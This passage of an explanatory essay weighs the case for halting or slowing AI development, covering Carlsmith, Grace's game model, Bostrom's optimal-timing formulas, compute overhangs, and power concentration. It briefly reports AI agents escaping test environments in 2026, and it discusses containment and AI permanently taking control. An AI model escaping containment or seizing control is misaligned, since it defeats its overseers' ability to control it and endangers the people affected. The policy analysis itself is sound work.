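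Delaying public releases might reduce the American lead over China even less. If distillation and similar methods put China six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and American companies hold back their new models for six months longer, Chinese developers lose about six months of models to learn from. The delay wouldn't slow AI development itself, since the companies would go on improving their models in private. The argument also depends on how much Chinese developers copy from American models, which is disputed.

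Pacing AI development across borders would be harder to verify than a ban on training. Inspectors can look for the pattern of a large training run in a data centre's power use. A waiting period restricts how a company uses a finished model, and from outside the building, a model helping to design its successor looks much like one answering customers. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but China would have to let them into its companies, and the United States would have to accept similar access in return.

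How much this matters depends on how long a slowdown needs to last. In his September essay, Amodei wrote of an extra year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

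## Would a halt be worth its costs?

People who say that a halt would never work can mean that it is unlikely to succeed, that it might do harm if it only partly succeeded, or that it might be undesirable even if everyone complied. A low chance of success alone is a weak reason not to try. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, and success would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the attempt removes one point of risk on average, which would justify a great deal of diplomacy. But if it also has a 30% chance of partial success, in which only careful developers stop, and that outcome would add 5 points of risk, the attempt increases the risk by half a point on average.

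### Building the brakes

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) weighs all three objections and still favours trying to restrain AI development. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic but writes here only for himself. He argues that safety research takes time, even if AI does most of it, so developers need "capability restraint", the ability to slow or steer AI development when safety requires it. Some opponents of restraint admit that in some realistic futures humanity survives only if AI slows down, and Carlsmith says their plan in those futures is to die.

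This argument supports building the ability to halt AI development more than it supports a halt today. Carlsmith wants governments and companies to be able to hold back if the evidence of danger gets stronger. Building that ability has much smaller downsides than a halt, and Barnett's warning that governments could lose it is a reason to start early.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within one country than about restraint between countries, though he is fairly pessimistic about both. Such regulation would require a company to convince a neutral body that its next step was safe, with a case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power stations and airliners. He thinks a limit on compute between rival countries could last a few years, perhaps longer, but doubts it could last decades. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth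 of a paused leader's compute would catch up in just over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half years. Ho's more recent guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, which would shorten those times to one year and two years. Carlsmith expects research to slow during a pause, which would lengthen both times.

A pause of a few years could still be worthwhile. Researchers would presumably tackle the easiest safety problems first, so the early years should reduce the risk most.

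### Was the idea dismissed too quickly?

Before the first open letter, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued for taking restraint seriously in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace complained of a double standard among people who feared AI. They would spend years trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet they thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. Grace also noticed a habit of treating any temporary delay as worthless.

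Grace thinks that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is good evidence that a government can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and that such caution can do serious harm.

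Grace doubts that AI development is an arms race. In one of Grace's games, each of two players has 10 units to lose and can spend 1 to build AI. If only one player builds it, that player takes the other's 10 units, but building AI carries a probability p of destroying everything.

| | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

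Grace sets p at 50%, where each player does best by copying the other. Below 45%, building is always better, as in an ordinary arms race. Above 90%, holding back is always better, and good information would be enough to stop everyone. Grace compares that case to how people everywhere avoid eating sand. Grace says the payoffs are invented, but they show why people who disagree about the danger also disagree about whether an agreement is possible.

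Grace's modest conclusion was that the first guess about whether to slow AI should be "probably", and that people should think hard before rejecting it. The complaint that slowing AI is a neglected idea no longer holds, now that the heads of leading AI companies call for a slowdown, but the double standard may well remain.

### The lives a delay could cost

About 170,000 people die every day. If a safe superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, even a perfectly enforced halt would lead to deaths that the technology could have prevented. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist.

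His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

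or when x is below about 97%. This says little about a temporary halt, because it leaves out the option of launching later at a lower risk.

A second model includes that option. People die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀, and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

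t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or no delay at all if the formula gives a negative number.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Starting risk of 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research progresses very slowly, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay. If it progresses very quickly, only a short delay is needed. Long delays make sense mostly when the pace of research is between these extremes, or when the initial risk is very high.

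Bostrom also expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study a system capable of superintelligence. He would therefore develop such a system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. MIRI's draft treaty would instead stop development well before anyone had such a system. Bostrom's timing depends on developers being able to contain the system and prevent its theft while they study it. The AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 are a reason to doubt that they could.

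In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Speeding up is the best course in some of Bostrom's scenarios. But Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he wrote in an online discussion of the paper that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is the correct one.

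A more specific weakness is the paper's death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million of the world's 8 billion people dying annually. The actual number is about 60 million, which matches Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. An average of 40 years left to live is reasonable, but most of those deaths are decades away, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes. Carlsmith uses 0.75% a year. If the starting risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, putting that rate in the formula raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. The best delay is probably somewhat shorter than that, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged.

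### How much safety must a year of delay buy?

Suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and an 80% chance of going well. Waiting a year lowers the risk of catastrophe by d. It also brings a background risk h, the chance that something else goes fatally wrong first. If the main aim is to reach a good future with superintelligence, waiting is worthwhile when

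(1 − h) × (0.8 + d) > 0.8

so d must be more than about 0.8 × h.

For someone who counts only people alive today, h is the chance that a person dies during the year. Someone who cares most about humanity's long-term future would instead use the yearly chance that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or another disaster ends that future, which Carlsmith puts at roughly 0.1%.

| Whose interests count | Background risk per year | Reduction in AI risk needed per year |
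|---|---|---|
| People alive today, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 2 percentage points |
| People alive today, at the actual death rate | 0.75% | 0.6 points |
| Humanity over the long term | 0.1% | 0.08 points |

Counting future generations makes delay easier to justify, because they lose little from a year's wait unless civilisation fails in the meantime. But whether a pause is worth starting depends more on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the first year lowers it by 2 percentage points, which easily justifies the delay under either set of values at the actual death rate. If it removes a hundredth, the first year lowers the risk by 0.2 points, which is enough only on the long-term view. If it removes a thousandth, neither set of values justifies waiting. Nobody has measured this rate, and a halt might lower it by keeping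 stronger models away from the researchers who need to study them.

Values have more influence on how long to wait. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 11 years for people alive today at the actual death rate. On the long-term view, it gives about 29 years, assuming that success ends the background risk.

Carlsmith thinks it would be easy to cut the risk by enough each year to justify several years of delay, though maybe not decades. He also criticises advocates who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety. Once the risk has fallen to 1%, removing a tenth of it lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points, which is roughly enough to justify another year of delay on the long-term view but not enough for people alive today. His biggest doubt is that existing AI might make the world more dangerous during the delay. If it raised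 the background risk from 0.1% to 1% a year, each year of delay would have to cut the risk from AI by 0.8 points instead of 0.08 to be justified on the long-term view.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors should accept even more risk. Real governments may be closer to those selfish actors. In a reply to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that voters and governments give little weight to people not yet conceived. Voters would also disagree with each other, because the old and the seriously ill have less time to wait for a cure than the young and healthy.

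### Progress that piles up

Chips and ideas could accumulate during a halt on training, and developers could use them all at once when it ends. AI policy researchers call this an overhang. Suppose that during a three-year pause, training efficiency still triples each year and chips deliver 49% more computing per dollar each year. A developer could then restart with about 90 times as much effective computing power for the same money. Before the pause, compute and efficiency together were growing about fifteenfold a year, so a 90-fold increase equals about 20 months of progress at that rate. The pause would have delayed AI by about 16 months, but the next training run could bring 20 months of progress at once.

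If companies also kept adding computing power at the old rate, the jump could be the full three years. The pause would then not have delayed AI reaching the new level, and researchers would have lost the chance to study the models in between. Bostrom mentions a worse possibility, in which the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control them.

Limiting new chips would make the jump smaller, as would raising the compute limit in steps, which Finke proposes. Carlsmith would replace a single pause with safety standards that developers must meet at each new level of ability. But an agreement could collapse without warning, and planned steps would be little help then.

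### Leaving the lead to careless developers

A partial halt tends to leave AI development to more reckless developers, since those most worried about safety are the most likely to stop. An exemption for national security could have a similar effect by moving the work from companies to armed forces, which would be less open and perhaps less competent at safety research. Carlsmith adds that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states, possibly permanently, and he thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this.

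To show how much depends on the rival, he assumes a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. Compared with your country getting there first, stopping alone adds 10 percentage points of risk and stopping together removes 40. If racing guarantees that your country gets there first, holding back lowers the risk as long as the rival has more than a 20% chance of holding back too. A government that badly wants to avoid a world led by its rival would need that chance to be higher.

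A developer that stops can still make a rival's AI safer by doing safety research that the rival uses. In one of Grace's models, a careful developer faces a reckless rival who spends nothing on safety. If the careful developer puts everything into safety, it cannot win, but the rival gets half the benefit of its research. This is still the careful developer's best choice, because a safer rival is better for it than an even chance of winning with unsafe AI. The result depends on the rival using the research, which is more plausible for a technique that is easy to adopt than for one that slows a model down.

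*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticizes a broader version of the objection, the belief that a country can make itself secure by dismantling safety rules to win the AI race. It argues that national security requires stronger regulation. This is a good reply to people who want to abolish testing or security requirements in the name of competition, but a less convincing defence of stopping alone, which could use up a country's whole lead.

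### Who would have the power to say stop?

Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve a technology without owning it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. Rival countries have no such neutral regulator. An international body might have to examine the methods used to build an American model to judge whether it was safe. If some of the body's staff were Chinese, the US government would expect those methods to reach any secret Chinese project, and the Chinese government would have the same fear about American staff.

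The countries could share all their methods, but the leader would give up much of its lead. They could merge their work into one project, but whoever controlled it might have no competitor. One country or bloc could enforce the rules on everyone else through overwhelming military power, the kind of plan that worries Carlsmith most. A simple ban needs no body to approve new models, but the countries would have to agree on who approves them before they could restart.

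Bostrom worries that a global ban might never end, since development could not continue anywhere else. He imagines officials who reach the planned launch date, decide today is too soon, and reason the same way at every later date. As in Quinn's self-torturer puzzle, but in reverse, each small extra delay looks sensible. An enforcement system that lasted that long could also push the world towards totalitarianism.

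Unrestrained AI could also concentrate power in a few companies or one government, and a slowdown might give other institutions time to prepare. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting expiry dates for their powers. He doesn't claim to know whether restraint would make concentrated power more or less likely overall. The danger that a halt would concentrate power probably grows with its length. For a few years, inspectors could focus on data centres and chip factories, but a halt of several decades would also require governments to monitor what researchers work on.

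Carlsmith concludes that international restraint, including some of its most ambitious and cooperative forms, deserves serious effort. He accepts that a particular plan's costs could outweigh its benefits even if a substantial risk from AI remained. He also rejects the view, which he associates with Yudkowsky and Soares, that people should give up technical safety research and work only for a ban. That research could help whether or not a ban succeeded, and a ban that lasted only a few years would accomplish little without it. His employer's chief executive, by contrast, still calls a pause undesirable.

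### Adapting to AI instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put less emphasis on the models themselves. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they consider the most neglected defence today. Much of this view appears in Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

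Resilience avoids many of the difficulties of a halt. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer no matter who built the attacker's AI model, and nobody has to define a threshold or trust a foreign government. Resilience also helps against open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which a halt would not remove from circulation.

The slow pace of human change also affects how much people would lose from a halt. Bostrom himself notes that new medicines need long clinical trials. If researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test, a pause in AI development may delay few cures. But if they are waiting for a discovery that requires a better model, a year's pause delays the cure by a year, however long the trials take.

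However, slow organisations are a problem for defence too. A criminal can use a new hacking model on the day it appears, while a hospital may take months to update its computers. Resilience would also do little against an AI system that permanently took control from people. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the "normal technology" view holds unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. Anyone who thinks such a discontinuity is likely has reason to want a means of halting development, as well as resilience, in place before it happens.
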